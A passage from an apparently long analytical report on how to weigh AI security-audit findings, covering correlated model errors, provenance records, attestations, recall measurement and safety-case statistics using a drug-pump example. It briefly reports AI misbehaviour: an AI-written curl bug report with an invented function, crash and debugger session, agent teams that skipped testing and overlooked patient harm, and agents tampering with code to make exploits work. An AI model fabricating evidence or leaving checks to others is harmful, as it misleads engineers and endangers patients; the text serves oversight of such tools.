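Multiplying odds has another problem, even when two sources agree. In the example at the start, each auditor alone would justify a probability of 47%, or odds of 8 to 9. Multiplying those odds together gives 64 to 81, or 44%, when the right answer is 88%. The result is too low because it counts the starting odds of 1 to 9 twice, once in each auditor's figure.

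This also settles whether two reports of "middle" confidence should raise or lower a reader's own, a question Kantor and colleagues leave open. The reports should lower it if both analysts first thought the threat was serious and then became less worried, and raise it if both first expected nothing and then found something. An auditor should therefore publish its starting probability with its final one, so readers can work out how much the evidence changed its estimate.

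All these rules assume independent reports. Kantor and colleagues warn of an echo chamber, in which one piece of information arrives through many channels and looks like many pieces. They doubt that more complex mathematics will solve this and prefer to track where reports come from. They propose labelling every report as a new event or an additional report about a known one.

They also want recipients to tell a source when its report turns out to be wrong, because nobody can state an algorithm's error rate without that feedback. This is harder once somebody merges several reports into one conclusion, since the mistake may be in any of the reports or in the merging. A harness that merges duplicates, as Cloudflare's does, should link each merged finding to every original report so that engineers can send their verdict to each contributing agent.

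### Many people with the same tool

One state government's cyber expert told Kantor and colleagues that automated warnings there were rated "High" if analysis had confirmed them or multiple sources had detected the threat, and "Medium" if a single source had detected it. That rule was reasonable when separate sources usually worked independently.

Linux kernel developers can no longer assume this. According to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, several researchers regularly find the same flaws at once when using AI, "often on the same day". Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, says the list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, with duplicates every day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools" in a post quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's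 *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

Under the state's rule, many of these findings would get a "High" before anyone had checked them. That grade may well be right for most of them, since Tarreau says that most reports are now correct, but that would be because the tool is accurate, not because many people ran it. If a tool is right 90% of the time and ten people get the same result from it, the chance that the result is right is still about 90%.

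Duplicate reports show that other people, including attackers, can easily find the flaw. Kernel developers therefore require reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public, but not to publish the code that triggers it. Ten duplicate reports give an engineer a reason to fix a confirmed flaw sooner.

A system administrator interviewed by Kantor and colleagues gave an example of real corroboration. A state agency asked the administrator's organisation to check its own logs for a threat the agency had seen. Those logs came from different machines on a different network, so a match would have been new evidence. For a drug pump, the equivalent would be a hospital's record that the pump gave a dose above the limit after a connection dropped.

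### How independent AI models are

Running the same model again is the cheapest way to get a second opinion, but it provides the weakest corroboration. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, but rerunning a model still can't expose a mistake it makes every time.

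Using different models helps, though less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, this is

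effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on the same measure.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall, so unanimity was informative. But a reader who assumed that the models erred independently would have expected one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts instead of one in 11. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Models might share fewer errors about code, where a test can often show which answer is right.

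The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied agreed even more and were right less often. Before starting work, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 of the 100 programming tasks, but only about 11 of those shared forecasts (13%) were correct. When the researchers asked the models to look for bugs in the finished patches, the models agreed on only 44 tasks, but about 17 of those agreements (38%) were correct. Mistaken agreements fell from about 76 to 27.

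The bug-finding prompt may not explain all of the difference, because the models could also see the finished work by then. Each model also judged the success of its own kind of agent, so the three were not quite auditing the same finding. Even so, the first result shows that a unanimous prediction of success can mean little when all the models tend to be optimistic.

Having one model check another's work does not remove the overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own patches and other models'.

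Using models from different companies doesn't establish that auditors are independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. In the same study, more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so better auditors may not be more independent.

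Gorbett and colleagues tested how much combining model families helps, using 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

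How often two auditors both accept a false claim depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both will accept about 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an auditor whose correlation with the other is 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%, but if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5%. A company choosing a second auditor should therefore consider its error rate before considering who made it.

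Some shared errors can be found without testing the system. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models accept both "the retry routine checks the dose limit" and "the retry routine does not check the dose limit", they share at least one error, whatever the pump does. The method misses the more dangerous case in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the study's example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and contradictions reveal 6 of those 10.

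Research on code suggests that mixing auditors may help. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) notes that models with similar overall performance often reach different verdicts on particular pieces of code, so they may be able to correct each other. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), however, requiring 70% agreement reduced false alarms about already patched code but missed more real flaws. In one case, the vote discarded a correct finding because only two models recognised the vulnerable code. Agreement is therefore better used to raise a finding's priority than to decide whether to report it.

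Giving auditors different views of the software may matter as much as using different models. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) trained one model on the text of the code, another on a tree of its grammatical structure, and a third on a map of the order in which its statements can run. The second and third models caught many flaws that the first missed. The combined system flags code if the text model does, or if both of the others do. In an audit of a pump's software, one agent could read the retry routine while another traces every path by which a command can reach the motor.

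### Agents that leave the checking to others

A harness can also produce agreement without much checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost low, but no program could do both.

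Programs built by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

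Another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that the program harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task.

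Making agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file. These were building tasks, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the size of the effect in an audit is unknown, but the same problem could easily occur there. For example, eight agents might each approve the pump finding on the assumption that another had tried it in the simulator. A harness should make one agent responsible for testing each finding on the whole system, and the audit report should count tests rather than approvals.

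### Evidence from the source itself

In May 2025, curl's maintainers received the slop report described earlier, with the invented function and crash. It described a supposed new way to attack curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) writes that the report included a proof of concept, instructions for setting up the test and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Stenberg lists the GDB session as invented too, along with the contents of the processor's registers, the small stores of data that a debugger displays.

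The function name, the crash, the debugger session and the register values all came from the same source, though a reader could easily have counted them as four pieces of evidence that supported each other. A language model can make invented details fit together, and it can write a convincing debugger session for an imaginary crash about as easily as for a real one. If 90% of true reports and 90% of invented ones include such a session, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the reader's mind.

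Searching curl's source code for the function would have taken seconds and settled the matter. The result depends on curl's code, which the reporter does not control. For the same reason, a test written by the source of a claim can be good evidence once somebody else runs it on the original software. Whoever runs the test should also read it to check that it can fail.

Invented evidence has become less common, at least at curl. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that AI tools now build working reproductions and test cases, and that the share of worthless reports remains low. Linux developers still tell reporters to test every reproduction thoroughly and to doubt the whole report if the AI tool can't produce one that works.

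Asking the source to describe its own methods doesn't solve the problem either. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg, in a FOSDEM keynote, described adding a question to curl's report form about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting they had used it. The harness should therefore record how an AI audit was done, since it can log each action as it happens, and the agent should not be able to edit the log.

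### What the provenance record should contain

The record needs enough detail for an engineer to repeat the work and to see what two auditors had in common. For the pump finding it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the pump finding | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The identifier of the exact revision, and a hash of the installed software | Testing the same software and checking whether a later version fixes the flaw |
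| Configuration | Dose limits, retry settings and the motor controller's version | Comparing the audited pump with those on the ward |
| Model | The exact version and its effort setting | Finding the right track record |
| Harness | Its name, version and checking stages | Seeing which checks the finding passed |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including any earlier findings the agent saw | Telling a fresh discovery from a review |
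| Files read | The retry routine and dose limit code, but not the motor controller's code | Finding gaps in what the agent knew |
| Commands and raw output | File searches and their results; no tests | Repeating the work and checking the agent's account of it |
| Who re-ran the commands | Nobody | Separating the source's evidence from everyone else's |
| First report or repeat | First report, with an identifier | Avoiding double counting |

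Linux developers already insist on the first two fields. They do not process a report without a version, and they reject "latest mainline" because it refers to different code from one day to the next. They also ask for any settings, permissions or timing that the bug depends on. The version rule saves work because a significant share of the reports they receive concern already-fixed bugs.

A second agent's prompt matters most when that agent agrees with the first. If it was shown the first agent's finding and told to check it, it may have found the argument convincing for the same reason the first agent did. If it searched the code without seeing the finding, its agreement is stronger evidence. Both methods are useful, but "confirmed by a second agent" could describe either.

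The list of files can reveal a shared mistake that using different models would not prevent. Suppose two agents from different companies both read an outdated design note stating that the motor controller has no dose check of its own. Both may then report the pump flaw even if engineers added that check last year, and their agreement would show only that they relied on the same note.

Raw output protects against honest mistakes as well as fabrication. Dolan-Gavitt's agent read the password file on the wrong machine. An engineer could have found this error in the exact command, but not in the agent's summary.

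Some of this information is too sensitive to share with every reader. Logs may contain patient data or a working attack, and a company may want to keep its prompts secret. The record can then state that the material exists and who holds it, and include a hash so that anyone who later gets access can check that it is unchanged. Linux developers use a similar compromise for AI-found bugs. The public report mentions that a reproduction is available, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

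### Standard formats and signatures

Audit tools can already exchange much of this record in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF). OASIS, a standards body, designed SARIF so that developers could combine results from different code analysis tools. A SARIF file can record the code revision, the files involved, how the tool ran, and when it first and last detected a problem. For a finding about a website, it can also include the web request and response.

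SARIF predates today's AI agents, and version 2.1.0 has no standard fields for a prompt or for the person who repeated a test. Tools can put these in the general-purpose list of names and values that SARIF allows for each result. But if one company names a field "prompt" and another names it "instructions", software that compares their findings may miss the match. Companies would need to agree on the names, as dogesec tried to do for Admiralty grades.

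The software that receives a SARIF file can also drop information. GitHub accepts up to 25,000 results per tool run but keeps only the 5,000 most severe. If two auditors report the same minor flaw but it falls outside the top 5,000 in one auditor's run, their lists will appear to disagree.

A SARIF file alone doesn't prove who wrote it. An auditor can prove authorship with an attestation, which is a signed statement about a piece of software. In-toto, an open-source project for recording how people build and check software, defines a common format. According to its *Statement layer specification*, a statement names its subject, gives the subject's hash, and identifies the kind of information that follows. The hash ties the statement to one exact file. If an agent had edited the source code to make its exploit work, the edit would be detectable because the hash of the edited code would not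 match that of the official release.

The statement can hold several types of information. One type, according to the security company Xygeni, records a single step with its inputs and products. For a pump test, the inputs would be the pump software, the simulator and the test script, and the product would be the log of rates sent to the motor. Other types cover vulnerability scans and the properties of software. Audit findings would probably need a new type, and the in-toto project considers proposals for new types.

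A signature shows that whoever holds a particular key signed this exact statement and that nobody has altered it since. DevGuard, a software security project, compares it to a sealed envelope, since the seal doesn't show whether the letter inside is true. The person who sent curl the invented debugger session could have added a valid signature to it.

A signature is stronger evidence that the log came from the test machine if that machine holds the key and the agent can't use it, provided nobody has stolen the key or tampered with the machine. It doesn't show that the test was any good. Signatures from two companies also don't make their findings independent, since both may have run the same model on the same code.

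### A second auditor for the pump finding

Suppose the manufacturer asks a second agent to examine the pump, and it also reports that retries skip the dose limit check. Before this, the finding had a 70% chance of being real. If the second agent has the error rates used earlier and is independent of the first, the probability rises to 95%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to only 79%, and if the second agent repeats the first one's report, it stays at 70%. A simulator run that showed the fault would raise it to about 99%.

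The audit report could put this in two sentences: "A second agent, using a different model and without seeing the first report, also found that retries skip the limit check. Both agents read the same code, and neither has tested it." An engineer could then give the finding higher priority for simulator testing without treating it as confirmed.

The manufacturer could also make better use of the second agent. The main doubt about the finding is whether the motor controller has its own dose check, and the first agent never read the controller's code. The manufacturer should have the second agent look for one there instead of reading the retry routine again.

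## What a report of no problems supports

Suppose the second agent reads the motor controller's code and reports no problems. Whether the manufacturer can conclude that the controller is safe depends on the agent's recall, which is the share of real flaws it reports. Grades on findings don't measure recall, because a missed flaw has no entry in the report to verify or grade. A reproduced crash, a 90% probability and an A1 each describe something an auditor found.

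An audit may report no problems because the code is sound. It may also report none because the agent skipped or misunderstood the file containing the flaw, or because a validator rejected a correct finding when it couldn't reproduce the fault.

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before the audit, that the controller contains a certain flaw. If the agent finds such flaws 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to

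0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 4%.

If the agent finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%, and the manufacturer has learned very little.

### How much AI auditors miss

Nearly all the published figures on missed flaws come from companies that sell security tools or AI services, and each company chose its own test. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) describes a test by Vercel, a cloud company with its own scanning tool. Vercel used a version of an open-source codebase from just before its developers fixed many vulnerabilities. The answer key contained 231 flaws that people had judged to be real. The best of 25 combinations of model and effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol at very high effort, found 71 of them (30.7%) with 96.3% precision. Twenty of the 25 found less than 20%.

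At medium effort, the same model found 49 flaws with 94.3% precision. A customer who looked only at precision would hardly notice that the model missed 22 more flaws at medium effort.

The pump finding is about a missing check, a kind of flaw that models often seem to overlook. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports how well 11 models found places where a program fails to check whether a user may open a record. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, chose this flaw because there is no dangerous function to search for. Recall ranged from 6.7% to 58.8%, and precision from 68.0% to 88.9%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had both the highest precision and the lowest recall.

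Mythos, the model line behind the Glasswing findings, shows a similar gap between precision and recall. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, it ranked 5th of 17 configurations on precision but 15th on recall, finding 13.9% of the missing checks. So high precision in the Glasswing reviews is no reason to assume Mythos found most of the flaws in those projects.

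In *The state of AI for security*, AWS, which sells a security-testing agent, measured both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. Twelve models judged 9,695 code samples, about half of them vulnerable. The others looked dangerous but contained a protection that made them safe. The models had one attempt at each sample and no tools.

When AWS asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, the models missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerable samples, but only because they flagged so much code, including 41.5% to 99.0% of the safe samples. When AWS asked for proof of an exploit, false alarms fell to 10.1% to 63.6%, and misses rose to 7.0% to 44.2%.

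Asking a model for proof makes its findings more reliable, but in AWS's tests it made "safe" verdicts less reliable. At the rates AWS measured, if GPT-5.6 Sol were given 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 safe samples and asked directly, it would call 9 of the vulnerable samples and 75 of the safe ones safe, so its "safe" verdicts would be right 89% of the time. If asked for proof, it would call 231 vulnerable and 414 safe samples safe, and those verdicts would be right 64% of the time. The other 11 models show the same pattern. AWS kept only samples that frontier models found difficult, so error rates on ordinary code should be lower.

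Recall also depends heavily on the test. Appen's *Security Benchmark*, from a company that sells AI training data, tested 21 models on 141 flaws that people had verified. Claude Opus 4.8 did best there, but it did badly on others:

| Test | Flaws to find | Share that Claude Opus 4.8 found |
|---|---|---|
| Ubl and Dodds | 231 known flaws in one codebase | 5.6% |
| Semgrep | Missing permission checks in open-source code | 14.3% |
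| Appen | 141 verified flaws in 41 benchmarks | 62.4% |
| AWS, asking for proof | Vulnerable samples written for the test | 83.6% |
| AWS, asking directly | The same samples | 99.8% |

Recall also depends on the harness. In Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models*, GPT-5.5 scored 89% in the harness that Hacktron sells and 49% in OpenAI's Codex. A model's recall figure is nearly meaningless without the harness and the type of flaw.

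### Different tools, different flaws

Two tools that search the same code often report different findings. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes what three AI scanners found in a 50,000-line Java application. Only 3 of the 59 distinct findings, or 5%, appeared in all three scanners' reports. Contrast recommends monitoring running applications as the remedy, and sells software that does this.

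The 5% agreement is poor evidence about missed flaws because the 59 findings include false ones, and scanners that raise different false alarms will disagree even if they miss nothing. The published counts are also inconsistent. Contrast says that 42 of the findings came from only one scanner each. With 3 reported by all three scanners, that leaves 14 reported by two. That makes 79 reports in all (42 + 2 × 14 + 3 × 3), but the scanners returned only 63. The clearest evidence of a miss is that the simplest scanner overlooked the two best-confirmed flaws, which both others found.

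Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a study by the security company Echo in which three models searched three open-source projects in the same harness. After Echo removed false findings, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three. That makes 143 detections, or about 48 per model, so the models found 39% of the 121 issues on average. Their true average recall is lower if all three missed other flaws.

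Even a single model finds different flaws each time it runs. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarises a test in which the security company Aikido ran 10 models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws. One run would miss a flaw that another found by starting elsewhere. For most models, the three runs combined found substantially more flaws than a single run.

How much repetition helps depends on why the agent misses flaws. Suppose its average recall is 30%. If it has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw in each run, three runs will find 66% of the flaws. If it instead finds half of the flaws 60% of the time and can never find the others, three runs will find 47%, and no number of runs will find more than 50%.

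PentesterLab also describes an Anthropic study in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their work kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that more flaws remained. An auditor who stops because the budget is spent should state that in the report.

### Planted flaws

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant flaws in the code and count how many the agent finds. Microsoft tested MDASH this way on a private sample driver containing 21 planted flaws, among them memory errors and faults in locking. MDASH found all 21 with no false positives. By the formula used earlier for an auditor's track record, the lower limit on its recall, at 95% confidence, is

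0.05^(1/21) ≈ 87%.

This limit applies to flaws like those Microsoft planted. Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, so a good candidate can presumably find its flaws in a limited time. Flaws that have survived years of review in real code may be much harder to find. The driver had never been published, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 96% of 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other. If the 96% means 27 of 28, the lower limits on the detection rates are about 84% and 65%. These flaws are real, but people were able to find them, and MDASH may do worse on the flaws that people have missed. Microsoft warns that the results do not predict how MDASH will do on future flaws.

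If an agent finds planted and real flaws equally easily, the planted ones also give an estimate of how many real ones it missed. Suppose the pump manufacturer plants 20 flaws in a copy of its software, and the agent finds 12 of them and 6 real ones. Its recall on planted flaws is 60%, so the 6 are probably about 60% of the real flaws. That suggests about 10 real flaws in total, of which the agent missed about 4.

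### Overlap between two auditors

A manufacturer can also estimate the total number of problems by comparing two auditors' lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries a mark.

Suppose one auditor finds 20 real flaws in the pump software, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests a recall of about two-thirds. If its 20 flaws are two-thirds of the total, there are 30 flaws:

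estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. The calculation works only if one auditor finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. It also assumes that every finding is real, so somebody has to remove the false ones first.

The estimate is too low when auditors tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the software contains 30 easy flaws, which each auditor finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each auditor finds 30 flaws, and about 24.6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 24.6, or about 37. The two lists together contain about 35 flaws, so the manufacturer would expect one or two more, but about 25 remain.

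The two auditors in this example don't influence each other, but their results overlap because both find the same flaws hard to detect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* about separate teams that write the same program. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

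AI models share some blind spots. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models all missed two flaws that Anthropic had described in its announcement of Mythos, unless the testers gave them very revealing hints. Comparing the five models' lists would not have suggested that either flaw existed.

Echo's counts give a rough estimate of how many flaws the models missed in real software. If each model has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, the number of flaws found by exactly one model should be (1 − p)/p times the number found by exactly two. Echo's counts were 100 and 20, a ratio of 5, so p is 1/6. This gives a total of about 288 flaws, of which all three models missed about 167. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of flaws found by all three models is 1.3, and the actual number was one.

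That fit is reassuring but based on a single flaw. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true total is higher than 288. If the models differ in ability or tend to search different parts of the code, the total may be lower.

If two auditors both report no flaws, there is no overlap between their lists from which to estimate how many flaws both missed. The manufacturer can instead make this estimate by comparing the lists from an earlier audit, before it fixed the flaws.

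### Failure-free trials

Testing the running pump supports a claim about how often it fails. If a fraction p of commands cause a dose above the limit, the chance that n random commands cause no such dose is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a tester runs 3,000 random commands and sees no dose above the limit, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 commands cause one.

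The tester has to draw the commands at random, in the proportions that occur in real use, and recognise every failure. The result applies only to that kind of use. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A pump that passes a test using commands from a general ward may still fail in intensive care.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 can also be correct while a dangerous flaw remains. Suppose that once in 10,000 commands, a nurse enters more than the maximum dose and the connection drops just before the check. A pump with the retry flaw would then deliver an overdose. A set of 3,000 random commands has only a 26% chance of including such a case, so the test would probably show nothing wrong. The true rate of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit, but a hospital group that sends a million commands a year would have about 100 overdoses.

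The tester can rule out much lower failure rates by concentrating on this case. If 3,000 over-limit commands, all interrupted just before the check, produce no overdose, the pump fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such cases. Since these cases make up 1 in 10,000 commands, the overall failure rate is below about 1 in 10 million.

Reading 3,000 lines of code without finding a problem is not equivalent to running 3,000 trials without a failure. In a trial of a pump, for example, the pump could fail and the tester would see it. An agent reading a line of code only judges it, and one misunderstanding can affect its judgement of every line. Reading the code again doesn't solve this because, as AWS observes, extra passes sample the same judgement again. No test confirms that code is safe in the way that a working exploit confirms a flaw.

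Random trials are also a poor test of security, because an attacker who knows which one command in a billion opens the pump will send that command.

### Confidence in a safety case

Engineers were asking what a clean record supports long before AI audits. Civil aircraft regulators, for example, wanted some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system runs for some period without failure, an observer who knows nothing else about it can give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. To give it a 50% chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

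A short test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety, partly because some faults rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Someone who wants strong confidence after a short test therefore needs good grounds for strong confidence before it.

An auditor's record provides only modest grounds for trusting a report of no problems. If n earlier uses of a method all succeeded, and nothing else is known about its reliability, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next use will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an auditor whose ten previous clean reports all proved correct, the chance that the next is correct would be 11/12, or about 92%. But nobody can be sure that a clean report was correct, because a flaw may still turn up.

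Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem nearly 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt was about whether the test set-up and the program checking the results could be trusted. They also distinguished evidence that a system has no faults from evidence that it fails rarely. A clean code audit is evidence of the first kind. It can raise the probability that no command gets past the dose limit, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

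Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that an assessor rarely has enough evidence to give a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor instead states one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

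Suppose an assessor is 70% confident, from the design and the audit, that a system has no faults. In the worst case, a faulty system would fail just more often than the acceptable rate b, because such a system is the most likely to pass the tests undeservedly. If θ is the initial confidence and the system passes n independent tests, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below b is at least

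θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)^n).

With θ = 0.7, b = 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 tests passed, this comes to about 98%. The audit provides some of the initial 70%, and the increase from 70% to about 98% comes from the tests.

The calculation assumes that the test results are independent, but they may not be if, for example, all the tests are too easy or the program judging them can't detect a certain kind of failure. In Salako and Zhao's model, if the same assessor started with a 10% suspicion that successes tend to come together, confidence could never rise above 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many tests the system passed. If the assessor believed only that failures were rare, instead of possibly absent, a very long run without failure would eventually lower confidence, because tests that can't reveal a failure would explain the run better than a low failure rate would.

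Salako and Zhao also show that an occasional failure can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because a failure counts against that explanation. The pump's tester can get similar reassurance by planting a fault in a copy of the software and checking that the test catches it.

Some engineers reject such calculations. Littlewood and Strigini mention practitioners they respect who think that estimating failure probabilities for design faults is infeasible and tempts people to fool themselves. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, acknowledges that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong". But leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty. A regulator who sees a calculation end at 87.5% at least knows that more tests of the same kind won't help.

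### What a clean report should state

A clean report should name the safety properties the agent checked, the parts of the system it read and didn't read, and its measured recall for that kind of flaw. Suppose the pump manufacturer patches the retry routine and has the new version audited, and the agent finds nothing. With invented figures, the report could contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the patched pump |
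|---|---|
| Property checked | No command above the drug's dose limit reaches the motor |
| Properties not checked | Alarm timing, readability of the screen, resistance to attack |
| Parts read | Network command handler, retry routine, dose limit code, motor controller |
| Parts not read | The drug database and a network library from another company |
| Search | Three runs, with the model, harness and effort setting named |
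| Measured recall | 16 of 20 planted routes around the dose limit |
| Tests on this version | 3,000 interrupted commands above the limit, with no overdose |

The list of unread parts matters because auditors have a financial reason to read less. The best run in Vercel's test cost $56 for 50 files, and Ubl and Dodds estimate the same model would cost more than $5,000 on a full production codebase. A list of files is not enough by itself. One Windows flaw that MDASH found involved six source files, and Microsoft says no analysis of a single file could have revealed it. The pump report should therefore list the routes the agent traced from the network to the motor.

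The audit found 16 of the 20 planted flaws, a recall of 80%, with a lower limit of about 60% at 95% confidence. If the manufacturer thought before the audit that there was a 30% chance of another route around the limit, the clean report would lower that to 8% at 80% recall, or 15% at 60%. The report is useful evidence, but a hospital would probably want a lower chance. The tests provide evidence about interrupted commands, but not about a route that nobody thought to test. Tests on the old version count for less, since the patch may have introduced a new fault.

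The entry for unchecked properties should stop readers from taking "no dose limit problems found" to mean "no problems". It is especially important outside security, where nobody has measured an agent's recall for properties such as alarm timing, so the entry there should read "recall unknown".

### What would settle recall

Measuring recall requires a list of flaws that doesn't depend on the agent. Appen built its list by having two experts review the code separately and a third check their work and add what both had missed. A manufacturer could do this for a random sample of the code that the agent marked clean. If the experts examined 300 randomly chosen routines and found no flaws, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the routines marked clean contained a flaw those experts could find. A program with 2,000 such routines could still have about 20 flawed ones,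 and the review could miss flaws that involve several routines.

Planting flaws takes less work than building a track record, and the manufacturer can repeat it for every new model version. People who don't work on the agent should choose the flaws, basing them on past recalls and fault reports instead of on what is easy to plant. As with a track record, if there are 59 flaws, the agent must find all of them for the lower limit on its detection rate to be above 95%. Testing each safety property separately would show where the agent is weak.

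The manufacturer should also keep every clean report and compare it with the flaws that hospitals, engineers and other auditors later find in the same version. For each of these missed flaws, the provenance record would show whether the agent had read the relevant code. AI companies could publish the same comparison for the open-source projects they have scanned. Useful numbers would take a year or more to collect, but they would come from real flaws rather than planted ones.

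## How readers respond to grades, and how to weigh a graded report

An engineer reading an audit report has to use its grades to decide what to test, what to fix and what to leave. Experiments with other kinds of AI output suggest that people make such decisions badly when they have only the AI's own account to go on, and better when they quickly learn whether the AI was right. Even an engineer who reads every grade as intended still has to decide which findings are worth working on.

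### Persuasive explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal probability for the answer. People's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about correctness that the internal probabilities contained.

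In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest gave only the model's confidence. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations but were no better at spotting wrong answers (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 for the shortest explanations). An audit tool that writes four paragraphs about a weak finding and two lines about a strong one could mislead an engineer in the same way. Making every explanation the same length would remove that cue.

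People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, though. Most knew little about the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but not replace it. An engineer can open the source code, which should help. The models in these experiments are also now old.

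### Learning what a score means

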